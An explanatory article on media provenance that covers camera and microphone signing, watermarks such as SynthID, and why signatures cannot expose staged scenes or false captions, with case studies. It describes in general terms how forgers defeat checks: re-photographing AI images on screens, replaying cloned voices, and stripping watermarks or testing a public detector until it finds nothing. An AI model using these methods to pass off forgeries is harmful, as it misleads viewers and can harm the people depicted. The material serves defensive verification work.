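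Apple runs a fraud analysis on the raw sensor data. According to Gregory, a private AI model scores whether the data has the physical characteristics Apple expects from its sensors, and Apple can revoke all the images from a sensor that drifts too far from them. That should help against someone who has broken into a sensor and is feeding it made-up data. It is less clear how the analysis would catch a photograph of a television, because a genuine sensor produced that data from real light. The model may also look for signs of screens, and Apple has reason to keep the details secret because a forger could use them. Gregory points out that specialised capture apps have checked for photographs of screens for some time. Apple also had suitable hardware years ago, since Liu and colleagues got their best results with the depth sensor in an ordinary iPhone 14 Pro.

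### A loudspeaker in front of a microphone

The same trick works with sound, and C2PA covers audio files too. A forger can use an AI tool to clone a politician's voice, generate a confession to taking a bribe, and play it through a good loudspeaker next to a recorder that signs what it captures. The microphone measures changes in air pressure, which the loudspeaker really does produce. The signed file passes validation even though the politician was not in the room.

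Engineers call this a replay attack because they first met it in systems that identify customers by voice, which a thief might try to fool with a recording of the account holder. Detectors look for signs of playback, such as the weak low notes of a small loudspeaker, resonances from its casing, or a second room's echo if the forger's source already contains one. ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, has included replay as a task since 2017. As with moiré, detectors do well on the kinds of loudspeaker, microphone and room they were trained on and much worse on others. In the 2021 round, systems trained on simulated replays had great difficulty with replays recorded in real rooms. Re-recording can also weaken the faint traces that other software uses to recognise a cloned voice, as photographing a screen does with AI images.

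Sound lacks a good equivalent of the depth map. A depth map can show that a street is only a picture on a flat television screen, but a loudspeaker playing one voice is a small source of sound at one point in the room, roughly as a mouth is. Several microphones can work out the direction of a sound, which would help if a supposed argument between four people all came from the same spot, but helps little when the recording has only one voice. Video makes forgery harder, since somebody's lips have to move and the camera's depth check may apply. But many damaging recordings are supposedly secret ones, with no picture and with the muffled sound that people expect from a phone in a pocket. That muffling also hides the defects of a loudspeaker. A watermark may be a more promising clue. If the company that generated the cloned voice hid one in the sound, the loudspeaker plays it along with the words,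 and some of it may reach the recorder.

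## Can a watermark reveal what the signature misses?

A watermark can sometimes expose a photograph of a screen. Suppose the forger's burning car came from an AI generator that hides a watermark in every image it makes. The television displays the watermark along with the car, and the signing camera photographs both. If the watermark is robust enough to survive this, a detector can find it in the signed file and cast doubt on the scene claim. The forger can avoid this by choosing a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

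### Embedding and detecting a mark

Recent image watermarks usually use two neural networks trained together. The encoder makes small changes across a picture's pixels, leaving it nearly identical. The decoder gives any picture a score that should be high if those changes are present. During training, developers randomly damage the marked pictures, for instance by cropping or compressing them, so that the networks learn to make and detect marks that survive. They also limit how much the encoder may alter a picture, because a stronger mark survives more damage but may become visible. A longer hidden message is harder to recover.

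SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, works this way for images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. The encoder marks the finished picture, so it can be used with any image generator. It also adapts the pattern to each picture, which makes the mark harder to copy from one image to another.

Somebody has to choose the score at which a picture counts as marked. A low threshold catches weakened marks but also flags more unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues compare the score with those of n pictures that they know to be unmarked:

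p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1).

Suppose a detector compares a picture's watermark score with the scores of 9,999 unmarked pictures, and four of them score at least as high. Then p is (4 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. An operator who accepts any p up to 0.001 would count this picture as marked, but would also wrongly count about one unmarked picture in 1,000. A platform that checks a million unmarked pictures a day would therefore get about 1,000 false alarms daily. A second comparison, with marked pictures, lets the system give no verdict in doubtful cases.

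The researchers tested a version of SynthID for outside partners on 10,000 images, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1 per cent. It recognised 99.98 per cent of the marked images after random digital changes, such as rotation, compression and added text, and 98.06 per cent after the harshest combinations of changes.

### Marks on AI output, marks on captures, and links

Marking AI output is the most widespread of the three uses. OpenAI joined the SynthID programme in May 2026 (The Next Web, *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*). In October, Google opened its detector to the public. It covers four companies and bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Later that month, Apple began adding SynthID to images from its Image Playground app and to some photos edited with AI (Chawake, 2026, *iOS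 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*).

The second use reverses the approach by marking genuine captures inside the device. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that this is more practical because a few manufacturers make most cameras and microphones, while anyone can run an AI model that adds no mark. Kherraz proposes putting a chip directly after the point where the sensor's signal becomes digital. Although Kherraz calls this watermarking, the chip would produce a cryptographic signature, so like other capture signing it could not show whether a camera filmed a real street or a screen displaying one.

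A watermark in the pixels of every capture would survive the loss of the manifest, but the marking software would be in millions of devices that forgers can buy and take apart. If they extracted the method, they could add the "genuine camera" mark to any fake. The mark might still help in one case, when someone displays an old war photograph and photographs it today. The old mark might show up in the new file and reveal that the scene had been photographed before.

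The third use is to carry a link. Social platforms often strip the manifest from a file, but a watermark can hold an identifier or web address that leads to a stored copy. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) sets out such a design for television. The watermark holds only an address and a position in the programme, and the verifier trusts only the manifest at that address, after checking its signature. If a forger copied the mark onto another programme, the verifier would find a manifest that did not match that programme.

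### Through the screen and into the camera

The idea of a watermark that survives being photographed goes back to StegaStamp, which Tancik and colleagues published in 2020 as a way to hide links in printed and displayed photographs. Researchers still use it as a benchmark, along with PIMoG, a later method designed for photographed screens. Both hide a string of bits and are usually judged by the share of bits the decoder gets wrong. For an unmarked picture, that share should be about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

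*Sim-to-Real* (2025), *NiMark* (2026) and *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) include tests of both methods with the camera 30 centimetres from the screen.

| Test at 30 cm | StegaStamp, bits wrong | PIMoG, bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim-to-Real* | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| *NiMark* | 1.13% | 6.94% |
| *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* | 0.14% | 1.60% |

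The mark survived every test, but error rates varied widely, and which of the two methods did better depended on the test. The results evidently depend on the equipment and set-up as well as on the watermark. Angle also matters for some methods. In the *NiMark* tests, which used a Lenovo laptop and a Samsung phone, a method called SRWSS got 12.4 per cent of bits wrong when the phone faced the screen squarely and 23 per cent when the phone was 30 degrees to the right, while StegaStamp's error rate hardly changed.

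*TIACam* (2026) tests its method on photographs of several monitors, taken with several phones, and on photographs of prints. On more than 300 photographs of screens, the method recovered 99 per cent of the bits in a 30-bit message and 98 per cent in a 100-bit message. It ties the message to stable features of the picture without changing the pixels, so it can only help if somebody registered the picture beforehand.

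How much damage matters depends on the use. A detector that only has to decide whether a mark is present can tolerate many wrong bits. A link needs the whole message. If errors are independent and 1.13 per cent of bits are wrong, the chance that a 100-bit message arrives intact is

0.9887^100 ≈ 0.32.

At 6.94 per cent it is less than one in 1,000. Designers can use some of the bits for error correction, which leaves fewer for the link.

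In some ways, these tests made the watermark easier to detect than it would probably be in a real forgery. The cameras in the distance tests were 20 to 40 centimetres from the screen, and nobody was trying to destroy the watermark. A forger would more likely film a large television from across a room and could weaken the watermark first. A strong watermark can also make a picture look worse. Of the eight watermarks that Gowal and colleagues compared, StegaStamp left the most visible flaws according to human raters, so a company that sells attractive pictures has reason to avoid it.

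The results do not carry over to SynthID. Gowal and colleagues' 30 transformations are all operations on a file, and none involves recapturing the image from a screen with a camera. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* similarly states that the mark usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression but may be lost after many alterations. In July 2026, a SynthID check exposed a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell that people had shared as screenshots. But a screenshot copies pixel values inside a device, while a photograph of a screen samples them again through a lens, with moiré, glare and blur. How often SynthID survives that step is still an open question.

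People can also get unreliable results when they use the detector through a chatbot. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini whether a picture posted by the White House carried a SynthID mark and got conflicting answers.

### A camera's signature and an AI mark in one file

If the watermark does survive, the verifier has a file with both a valid camera signature and an AI generator's watermark. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, built files with a closely related conflict, using editing software in place of the forger's camera.

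The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and hid a 256-bit message in each with Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They then signed copies of the images with two different C2PA manifests. The accurate one recorded that an AI model had created the image. The misleading one listed only an edit in a fictitious program called PhotoEditor and left out the type of source. Both signatures were valid.

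Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site, reported the image as AI-generated with the first manifest and as human-edited with the second. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' home-made certificate. The site did not check for the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues propose running both checks and comparing the results. Their program looks for a valid manifest, checks whether it discloses AI, and counts the watermark as present if the decoder gets at least 75 per cent of the bits right. It raises an alarm when a file has a valid manifest with no AI disclosure but carries an AI watermark. The program classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 misleading files whose images the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The decoder got an average of 50.2 per cent of the bits right on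 unmarked images and at least 90.2 per cent on every damaged image.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups were so far apart that almost any threshold would have separated them. The researchers chose the watermark, knew the hidden message, tested only one scheme and never photographed a screen. Still, the 75 per cent threshold is low enough to allow for the damage measured in the recapture tests, where 77 per cent of bits were recovered correctly even with SRWSS at an angle. If Pixel Seal survived recapture as well, the same comparison would catch the photographed television.

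The paper calls a file with this conflict an "authenticated fake", but that is too quick for a photograph straight from a camera. The intact hash shows that the mark was already in the picture when the camera signed it, which leaves several possibilities:

- The camera photographed an AI image on a screen or in print.
- A real street contained an AI-made advertisement, and the detector picked up the mark from that part of the frame.
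- The phone's own AI editing added the mark before signing.
- A stored file reached the signing step by another route, as happened with Nikon's camera.
- The detector raised a false alarm, or someone displayed a picture with a forged mark.

A verifier should therefore withhold the "camera" label until someone has looked at the picture. It would then be most useful to know where in the frame the mark lies. Some watermarks can already mark separate areas of an image, though Gowal and colleagues list marks that cover only part of a file as future work for SynthID. A depth map could also show whether the marked area is a flat panel or the whole street.

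### Microsoft's 60 combinations

A validator can notice the conflict only if it runs both checks, and it would often skip the second if it followed the most detailed published analysis of how to combine them. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a February 2026 Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, works out what a validator could conclude from a C2PA manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint here is a short code computed from the picture's general appearance and kept in a database, so that slightly altered copies still match.

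The manifest can be absent, present with a matching hash, or present with a mismatched hash. The watermark and the fingerprint have five possible results each, including a failed lookup. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations and find that 20 give high confidence. In 16 of these, the file contains a manifest that validates, and the other two methods make no difference. In the other four, the manifest is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. Fingerprints never produce high confidence by themselves. Because the 20 are kinds of outcome, they do not imply that a third of real files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable result until C2PA is more common.

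In this analysis, "high confidence" means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that its assertions are unchanged. Young and colleagues call the assertions accurate only where Microsoft is the signer and the file was both created and signed online. Their whole analysis assumes a secure cloud service that records every file in its databases. They conclude that high confidence is not feasible for an ordinary offline camera without a protected area in the hardware.

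The photographed television is not among the 60 combinations that Young and colleagues list, though they say their table is not exhaustive. Its camera manifest validates, but its watermark, if it survives, leads to the manifest of a different file. In the nearest rows, the manifest validates and the decoder finds a mark that the registry doesn't recognise, and the result is still high confidence. The suggested procedure also stops as soon as a manifest validates, without checking for a watermark. This is reasonable if the only question is whether the file has changed. To catch a recapture, a validator would also have to check for a watermark, which would require an extra detector run on every signed photograph and produce some false alarms.

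### When the detector finds nothing

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 signed photographs, 1,000 show AI images on screens. If 60 per cent of those images were watermarked and 90 per cent of the watermarks survive the camera, the detector finds 540 of the fakes and misses 460. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags 99 of the 99,000 other photographs, so about 85 per cent of its warnings are correct. Fakes make up 1 per cent of the whole set and just under half a per cent of the photographs with no warning, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the scene was real.

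A watermark is weaker still against someone who plans ahead. A forger can run an open model on their own computer, where the watermark is optional. Nemecek and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion XL's built-in watermark before adding their own. A forger using a commercial generator can try to remove the watermark, and Young and colleagues cite methods that do so almost perfectly with little loss of quality. If the detector is public, the forger can keep altering the picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Google's ban on bulk queries slows this down, but it also prevents a newsroom from checking its archive.

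A watermark alone cannot show that a scene was staged. If an activist tows a real wreck into a street and photographs it, an AI watermark detector correctly finds no mark, because no generator made or altered the picture. A watermark showing that a camera captured the scene would also be correct. Nor can a watermark expose the stranger's false description of an electrical fire as an attack, because the description is in a social media post and the mark is in the pixels. A watermark could link to the original manifest, where a recorded date or place might contradict the caption, but the evidence would come from the manifest.

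A result of "no AI watermark found" can even mislead viewers if they take it as support for the caption. An authentic recording of the burnt-out car would give that result whatever caused the fire. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and visual evidence, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that neither credentials nor watermarks verify the event in the picture. For decisions with serious consequences, they recommend records obtained from an authenticated source and confirmation through an independent channel. For the burnt-out car, that could mean requesting the incident report directly from the fire service.

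## What can a signature say about a staged scene?

If an activist tows a burnt-out car into a side street, scatters bullet casings around it and photographs it, the photograph can pass every check described so far. Even a phone that signs images in the sensor and measures depth would detect nothing wrong, because the car is solid. The event claim is still false, because the car burned somewhere else.

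### Staging and its neighbours

Staging means arranging real people or objects in front of a camera so that viewers believe something false about what happened. Arrangement alone is common and usually harmless. A portrait photographer tells the sitter where to stand. A fire service might tow a wreck into the same side street to film a reconstruction, labelled as one on screen, for its trainees, and a film crew might tow one there for a thriller. These people arrange as much as the activist does, but their viewers know the scene was arranged.

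Recapture, like staging, puts something misleading in front of the lens, but it uses a picture, so a depth sensor may detect that the supposed street is flat. The sensor can't expose a staged street this way because the street is real. False context involves no arranged scene. The stranger who described an electrical fire as an attack lied in the caption of an authentic photograph.

The same frame of a wreck and some bullet casings could come from the reconstruction, the thriller or the activist. They differ in what viewers know or have been told, which isn't in the frame. A recording can therefore become deceptive long after a camera signs it. If somebody posts ten seconds of the thriller as news, viewers form the same false belief as if the film crew had set out to fool them.

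Some cases are less clear. If a photographer misses two politicians' handshake and they repeat it for the camera, viewers of the photo are right that the two shook hands but wrong if they think it shows the first handshake. Few people care about that mistake. A second take matters much more when a court wants to know how and when something happened, as in a case involving a Baltimore police officer.

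### The argument in four steps

The activist's success doesn't depend on a weakness in the phone. It follows from a short argument that applies to any device:

1. The data that a device signs depends only on what reaches its sensors and on the state of the device itself.
2. Within the limits of their means, a stager can arrange a scene that sends the sensors what a real event would have sent.
3. A verifier who sees only the signed data must then give the staged recording and the real one the same verdict.
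4. So the signed data alone cannot certify the event claim.

Let x be everything that reaches the sensors, d the state of the device (its clock, settings, firmware and keys) and R the signed record. The first premise is that R = F(x, d), where F is a process the manufacturer designed. The verifier applies a rule V to R. If x and d are the same for a staged scene and a real one, so are R and V(R). Some signature methods mix in a random number, but that number doesn't depend on the scene. The stager doesn't have to copy a particular event, only to produce data that some real event could have produced.

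An exact match is more than the argument needs. Two kinds of recording may overlap without being identical, and statisticians measure the gap between them with a number δ called the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two kinds of data follow the same pattern and 1 when they never overlap. For any rule at all,

(share of real recordings accepted) − (share of staged recordings accepted) ≤ δ.

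If δ is 0.1, a verifier that accepts 95 per cent of real recordings also accepts at least 85 per cent of staged ones. Better software can approach this limit but cannot beat it. Accepting fewer staged recordings would require data that differs more between real and staged recordings, or evidence from elsewhere.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of what each verification method can support. They separate the origin of a file from the factual truth of its content, and write that a valid manifest can support the chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture occurred.

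### What more sensors would add

The first premise is the most secure of the three. Gregory describes Apple's Reference Image as a strong defence of "the photons that crossed the sensor", which is a fair summary of what sensor signing can protect. Light from the activist's wreck entered the lens in the ordinary way.

A device could record and sign more than light, including depth, sound, movement, position and nearby radio signals, and each addition would make x richer. Someone feeding a camera false data would then face a serious obstacle, having to invent a depth map that fits the picture and a movement record that fits both. A stager doesn't have to invent any of this, because the street really is three-dimensional, the actors really shout, and the phone really shakes in the runner's hand. Extra sensors catch a stager only when they record something the stager forgot or could not arrange.

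A device's state can include a recording from before anybody pressed the button. If the device signs that too, the stager has to make those earlier seconds look innocent as well. The premise still holds, but it now covers a longer period.

### What the stager can afford

Most of the practical disagreement is about the condition in the second premise. Two people with a tray of food can stage a street assault. It is much harder to stage a scene with a crowd of 50,000, an exploding bridge, a flooded town or a well-known president. The harder a scene is to stage, the fewer people can do it and the fewer of those have a reason to, so a viewer can rely more on a signed recording of it.

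An example with made-up numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 of the online videos that appear to show a hallway fight are real, 500 are staged and 10,000 are AI-generated. For videos that appear to show a bridge collapsing, suppose 100 are real, one is staged and 10,000 are AI-generated. Suppose also that genuine cameras sign every real and staged video, and that no forger gets a camera to sign a generated one.

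| Video appears to show | Chance that it is real, before checking | Chance that it is real, with a sound capture signature |
|---|---|---|
| A fight in a hallway | 1,000 ÷ 11,500 ≈ 9% | 1,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 67% |
| A collapsing bridge | 100 ÷ 10,101 ≈ 1% | 100 ÷ 101 ≈ 99% |

In both rows the signature removes only the generated videos. For the bridge, that leaves little doubt that the collapse happened, because almost nobody stages one. So a capture signature can strongly support a claim that an event happened when we also know that the event is hard to stage. That knowledge comes from outside the file, and the conclusion is still only probable.

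The cost of staging a scene protects viewers less than it might seem to, though. A government that wants a pretext for war has soldiers and explosives and can close streets. Someone with no money can record an existing film set or military exercise, or add one actor to a real riot. Someone who needs a storm can wait for one. A famous person is difficult to impersonate in close-up but much easier at forty metres in poor light.

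Stagers can also repeat a scene until it looks right, which isn't possible with a real event. If each attempt has a one in five chance of satisfying an expert, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. The camera signs all ten recordings, so the stager can publish the best one without viewers learning about the others.

### Evidence from outside the file

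The third premise applies only to a verifier who has nothing but the signed data, and hardly any careful verifiers are so limited. Editors call the person who filmed. Investigators look for footage from a second camera, compare the background with satellite pictures or ask the hospital. In Jia and colleagues' notation, an assessment depends on both the asset and the verification setting, including what the verifier can access. Two people with the same pixels can therefore reasonably reach different conclusions.

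This premise also allows for a recording that contains evidence against its own story. The argument shows that signed data cannot prove an event was unstaged if the staging was done well. But many stagers do it badly, and some leave proof in the file. For example, the file data of some videos from the Donbas in 2022 pointed to dates before the events they were supposed to show. Four documented cases, three of which predate camera signing, illustrate how staging is discovered in practice.

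### The anteater

In 2017 the Brazilian photographer Marcio Cabral won a category of Wildlife Photographer of the Year with *The night raider*, a picture of an anteater beside a termite mound in Emas National Park. The Natural History Museum in London, which owns the competition, disqualified the picture in 2018 after third parties sent evidence that the animal was probably stuffed.

A visitor centre at one of the park's gates keeps a stuffed anteater on open display. The museum obtained high-resolution photographs of it and asked five scientists to compare them with the winning picture. Three were the museum's own, two mammal experts and a taxidermy specialist, and the others were an expert on South American mammals and an anteater researcher. Working independently, all five concluded that the posture, the build, the raised tufts of fur and the pattern on the neck and head were too similar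 for these to be two different animals. The investigation took just over three weeks.

Cabral denied it. He produced a witness who said he had seen the live anteater, and raw files that Cabral said came from before and after the winning shot. None of the files showed the anteater, and Cabral explained why he had no other pictures of it. The museum concluded from the available evidence that the animal was probably stuffed.

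If the camera had signed its photographs, the winning file would have passed verification. Nobody accused Cabral of adding the animal to the image afterwards. The camera recorded a solid object with real fur at a real termite mound, so a depth check of the kind Sony sells would also have found a three-dimensional subject. Signed times on the raw files could have confirmed the order of the shots and the gaps between them, but not whether the animal was alive. The museum would still have had better evidence on which to base its questions.

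The case also illustrates the third premise. The judges gave the picture a prize. The museum withdrew the prize once it also had photographs of the specimen at the gate, although the picture itself had not changed.

The competition had faced a similar problem a few years earlier. Australian Museum's *Wildlife Photographer of the Year* reports that the judges stripped the overall winner of the prize for *Storybook Wolf* after the London museum concluded that the picture was most likely staged. The wolf was suspected to be tame. A few seconds of video might expose a stuffed animal, because it differs physically from a live one, but a tame wolf filmed jumping a gate really is jumping it. The picture is misleading because of the animal's history, which the light from the scene doesn't carry.

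The museum's rules forbid pictures that fool the viewer or "misrepresent the reality of nature". These rules concern what viewers come to believe, and the museum needed people who knew about anteaters to enforce them.

### The hero boy

A video posted to YouTube in November 2014 seemed to show a Syrian boy running through sniper fire, falling as if hit, then getting up and leading a girl to safety. WITNESS's *Will the Syrian Hero Boy Make Us Question Everything We See?* (2014) describes how the clip spread from the channel of Shaam, a respected collector of videos by Syrian citizens, to the *New York Daily News* and the *Telegraph*. The *Telegraph* named the town where the incident had supposedly happened and reported that experts saw no reason to doubt the video. More than five million people had watched it by the time the BBC traced it to a Norwegian film crew.

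The director, Lars Klevberg, shot the video in Malta. According to The Independent's *Footage of Syrian boy 'braving sniper fire' to rescue girl was faked*, the children were professional actors and Syrian refugees volunteered to react in the background. *Fake Syria Video* (Marsh, 2014) puts the public funding at US$54,000.

A signing camera on that set would have signed every take. The rubble and the children were really there in front of the lens. If the crew had added gunshots or dust afterwards in a program that follows the C2PA standard, the record would have listed the edits. But news footage is edited too, so "sound added" or "clip trimmed" would hardly have alarmed anyone. A signed location might have placed the camera in Malta, but the crew could have avoided that by leaving location switched off, as many people in a war zone would for their own safety.

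Snopes' *Syrian Hero Boy* (2014) reproduces remarks by the producer, John Einar Hagen, that showing children survive gunshots was meant to hint that the film was not real. Many viewers saw heroism instead. Those who doubted the video did so largely because of the information around it. WITNESS points out that Shaam's videos usually had Arabic titles and some explanation, while this one had an English title and no place, date or name. *What to look out for before sharing stories from social media* reports that the BBC desk checking material from the public judged the clip too suspicious to share. The desk's checks start with a conversation with the source, which led to the answer in this case because the source was a film crew that soon admitted staging the clip.

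Klevberg's film also shows how little separates fiction from staging. With opening credits, it would have been a short drama about children in war. In *Press Release from Filmmakers Regarding "Syrian Hero Boy"* (2014), published on the site of the investigators' group Bellingcat, Klevberg and the producers apologised for "releasing this film as real" and said they had always planned to reveal that it was fiction. Viewers were misled only by the way the film was released, which a signature made earlier, on set in Malta, could not have recorded.

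In 2014, making a convincing minute of false war footage took a crew, a cast and tens of thousands of dollars. In 2026, an AI generator can produce something similar for very little. A reliable capture signature would push the price most of the way back up to what Klevberg paid. That would stop a great many people, but it would not have stopped Klevberg, who had grant funding.

### Thirty silent seconds in Baltimore

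On 24 January 2017 Richard Pinheiro, a Baltimore police officer, was searching an alley where a colleague had watched suspected drug deals. According to Judge Reed's March 2020 appeal opinion in *Richard Pinheiro v. State of Maryland*, the officers found a bag of capsules while their body cameras were running, then left and switched the cameras off. Pinheiro went back alone and, by his account, found a second bag. When he showed it to the others, he learned that his camera had not been recording.

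The officer returned to the alley, put the bag of drugs in a red can, placed the can under some rubbish and walked out. Then he pressed record, said "I'm going to check here", walked in again, picked up the can and held the drugs up to the camera. He uploaded the video to the police evidence system without mentioning the second take. Prosecutors charged a man with possession of the drugs. The Intercept (2017) reports that the man could not pay his $50,000 bail and spent seven months in jail.

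Pinheiro had overlooked that the camera films continuously without sound while it is on, and that pressing record saves the previous 30 seconds. That silent footage showed him carry the bag into the alley, hide it and leave. The Intercept credits the public defender's office with finding it. When the prosecutor asked for an explanation, Pinheiro admitted that he had re-enacted the find, because officers lost holidays if they forgot to switch on the camera. A judge convicted him of fabricating evidence and of misconduct in office and sentenced him to three years, suspending all but the time he had already served. The appeal court upheld both convictions.

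A signature would have fully backed the video, which came from a genuine police camera, in an unbroken take, at the time shown. Reed observes that the time stamp created an "affirmatively misleading record" of when Pinheiro had found the drugs, because it correctly showed the time of the staged scene instead. An independent time stamp of the kind C2PA uses would have given that misleading record even more weight.

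Signing would have helped in one respect, by making the evidence of staging harder to hide. That evidence was in the first half-minute of the file, so anyone could have removed it by trimming the start. With a signature over the whole recording, cutting any part of it breaks the hash or shows up as an edit that somebody has to explain.

Luck also helped preserve the footage of Pinheiro hiding the bag. If he had waited another half-minute to press the button, the camera would have overwritten it. A later report by the Maryland Attorney General on a crash involving Baltimore police describes cameras that keep the full minute before activation, still without sound. Keeping more footage from before activation could be a general remedy against staging, but it would require more storage and reduce privacy.

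On appeal, Pinheiro argued that the video was a truthful re-enactment showing roughly where and how he had found the drugs. Reed's answer closely fits the definition of staging. Department policy allowed for forgotten cameras, as long as the officer recorded the reason, and the training covered a simple way to do it, which was to look into the camera and explain what had happened. One spoken sentence at the start would have made Pinheiro's video an acknowledged re-enactment. Forgetting to record breached policy, but the crime was making a video that he knew did not honestly represent what it appeared to show, intending viewers to take it as authentic.

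The silent footage shows an officer hide a bag of drugs and come back for it, but not where he got the bag. The footage would look the same whether he had found the bag earlier and put it back or brought it along to frame somebody. The courts convicted Pinheiro of faking the discovery, which the video could prove. No camera had recorded how he first got the drugs, so the courts' evidence on that point was his word and the circumstances of the search.

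### Scripted clips in 2026

Much of what fact-checkers deal with is short drama reposted from its original account as news. In August 2026 a video circulated on X of a young woman beating up several men who harass her in a hallway and try to take her bag. Lead Stories, in *Video Shows FAKE Incident Of Girl Beating Up Men Who Harass Her* (2026), traced it to Campus Univers Cascades, a French stunt team whose account openly describes its members as stuntmen, fighters and performers. A month later, Anika K (2026), in *Viral Video of Food Vendor's Tray Being Flipped by a Person*, reported that a clip of a man flipping a street vendor's tray and throwing the food at him was also staged.

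The stunt team seems to have deceived nobody. Its followers knew what they were watching, and the false belief began when someone reposted the clip as a real attack. In the terms used here, the team made fiction and the reposter supplied a false context. If the team had filmed with a signing phone, the manifest would have been accurate, including the entry for a "real-life source", because the camera would have recorded real people falling over in a real hallway.

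The clip's origin exposed it, so provenance in a broad sense was useful here. A viewer who could follow the copy back to the first posting would have seen the team's own description. A camera's signature does not lead there, because it identifies the phone model and not the account that published the video. The Pakistani broadcaster ARY News used the same method on a clip in which a schoolgirl appears to pull a gun on men who are bothering her father. *Reality of viral video showing schoolgirl protecting father surfaces* quotes the source channel's statement that it posts "CCTV-style scripted videos" and notes that the same vehicle appears in several of the channel's other films. The clip alone would not have revealed that the vehicle was a regular prop. The CCTV style matters because people are used to thinking of a fixed camera high on a wall as impartial.

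### When the accusation is acting

This limit also hurts people who record real events. If a staged scene and a real one can produce the same signed data, a signature cannot prove that a real scene was not staged, and anyone who wants to deny it can say that the people in it are actors.

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer, who gave television interviews at the scene with his head bandaged and his face covered in blood. AAP FactCheck's *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* describes how social media users then shared a picture that seemed to show a make-up artist applying fake blood to Ostrovsky before the attack, and offered it as proof that he was a "crisis actor", someone paid to play a victim. 1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025) reports that he first saw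 such images while bullet fragments were still lodged in his head.

The make-up picture was AI-generated. For *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online*, Full Fact ran it through Google's reverse image search, which labelled it as made with Google AI, a label that appears when a picture carries a SynthID watermark. But Gizmodo found that Grok, ChatGPT and Claude all wrongly identified the picture as real.

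That removed the supposed evidence of staging but could not remove the accusation, which needs no evidence. Soon after he was shot, Ostrovsky had taken a selfie that newspapers published widely. If the phone's sensor had signed it, the signature would have fully answered anyone who called the selfie AI-generated. But according to Ynetnews' *'Covered in ketchup'*, people were also saying that the blood was ketchup or paint, and a sensor would sign a photo of ketchup just as it would a photo of blood. Ostrovsky later told an Australian inquiry that all this had happened while staff were preparing him for the operating theatre, and that some of the material was still online, including a YouTube video that called him a crisis actor.

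The difficulty of staging a large event ought to help here, because faking an attack with 15 dead and dozens of wounded would take the cooperation of hospitals, police and hundreds of witnesses. Conspiracy theorists avoid this problem by accusing one person of faking an injury, which would be the easiest part of the event to stage. Any make-up artist could create a single head wound.

Signed footage can also be used to support a false claim that real events were staged. In October 2022, an Instagram post offered several clips as proof that scenes of war in Ukraine were staged. O'Rourke (2022), in *Video clips mischaracterized as showing fake Ukraine war footage*, found that they showed work behind the scenes of a music video and a science-fiction film. With capture signatures, the clips would have passed every check because they were real recordings of real performers, and a viewer could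 have taken the mark as confirmation that they showed actors faking the war.

Every exposed case of staging makes these denials easier. Human Rights Watch (2014) said that Klevberg had helped war criminals dismiss credible images of abuse. WITNESS made the same complaint with regard to the Syrian government and its allies, who had long tried to discredit activists' footage. Gregory recalls that WITNESS and its partners began building signing tools about fifteen years ago, partly in reaction to claims that real footage from places like Syria was false. Those tools, and now Apple's, can be used to rebut claims that a video was computer-generated or altered. As such rebuttals become routine, people who want to deny an inconvenient recording have a reason to claim instead that it was staged, which a signature cannot disprove.

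People who film small events are the most exposed to the suspicion that their recording was staged. Faking a beating by two men in an alley takes no budget, so the argument that staging costs too much gives almost no protection to someone who filmed a real one. A medical record or a second witness would help that person far more than a better camera, but someone filming alone at night may have neither.

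## Can signed time and place expose a false caption?

Suppose someone films a real beating in an alley and posts it with an accurate description. A year later, a stranger reposts the clip as a police assault in another country. Nobody staged or altered anything, and the recording would pass every check described so far. Presenting an unaltered recording with a wrong time, place, identity or explanation is called false context.

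Unlike staging, a false caption often misstates a fact about the capture, such as the day or the city. A device can record and sign those facts, so a signed record can sometimes contradict the caption.

### Forms of false context

The photograph of the burnt-out car, or a video of the same fire, could mislead in at least five ways.

| Form | What someone might do | What signed time and place could show |
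|---|---|---|
| Old footage given as new | Post the picture two years later, during a riot | The picture is two years too old |
| Wrong place | Say that the car burned in another city | The camera was elsewhere |
| Wrong people | Name a bystander in the picture as the person who lit the fire | Nothing, in most cases |
| Wrong cause | Blame an attack for an electrical fire | Nothing |
| Selective framing or cutting | Leave out the fire engine, or start the clip after smoke has come from under the bonnet | Nothing about the missing part |

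False captions often misstate both the time and the place. When a video of one war is posted years later as news from another, the signed time or the signed place alone would expose the caption.

Selective framing is a borderline case. Cropping a photograph afterwards counts as an edit, but pointing the camera away from a fire engine or starting to film a minute late produces an unaltered recording.

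### How common is false context?

Most figures on false context come from counting fact-checkers' articles. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and that they can test, so these counts don't measure how much of it people see.

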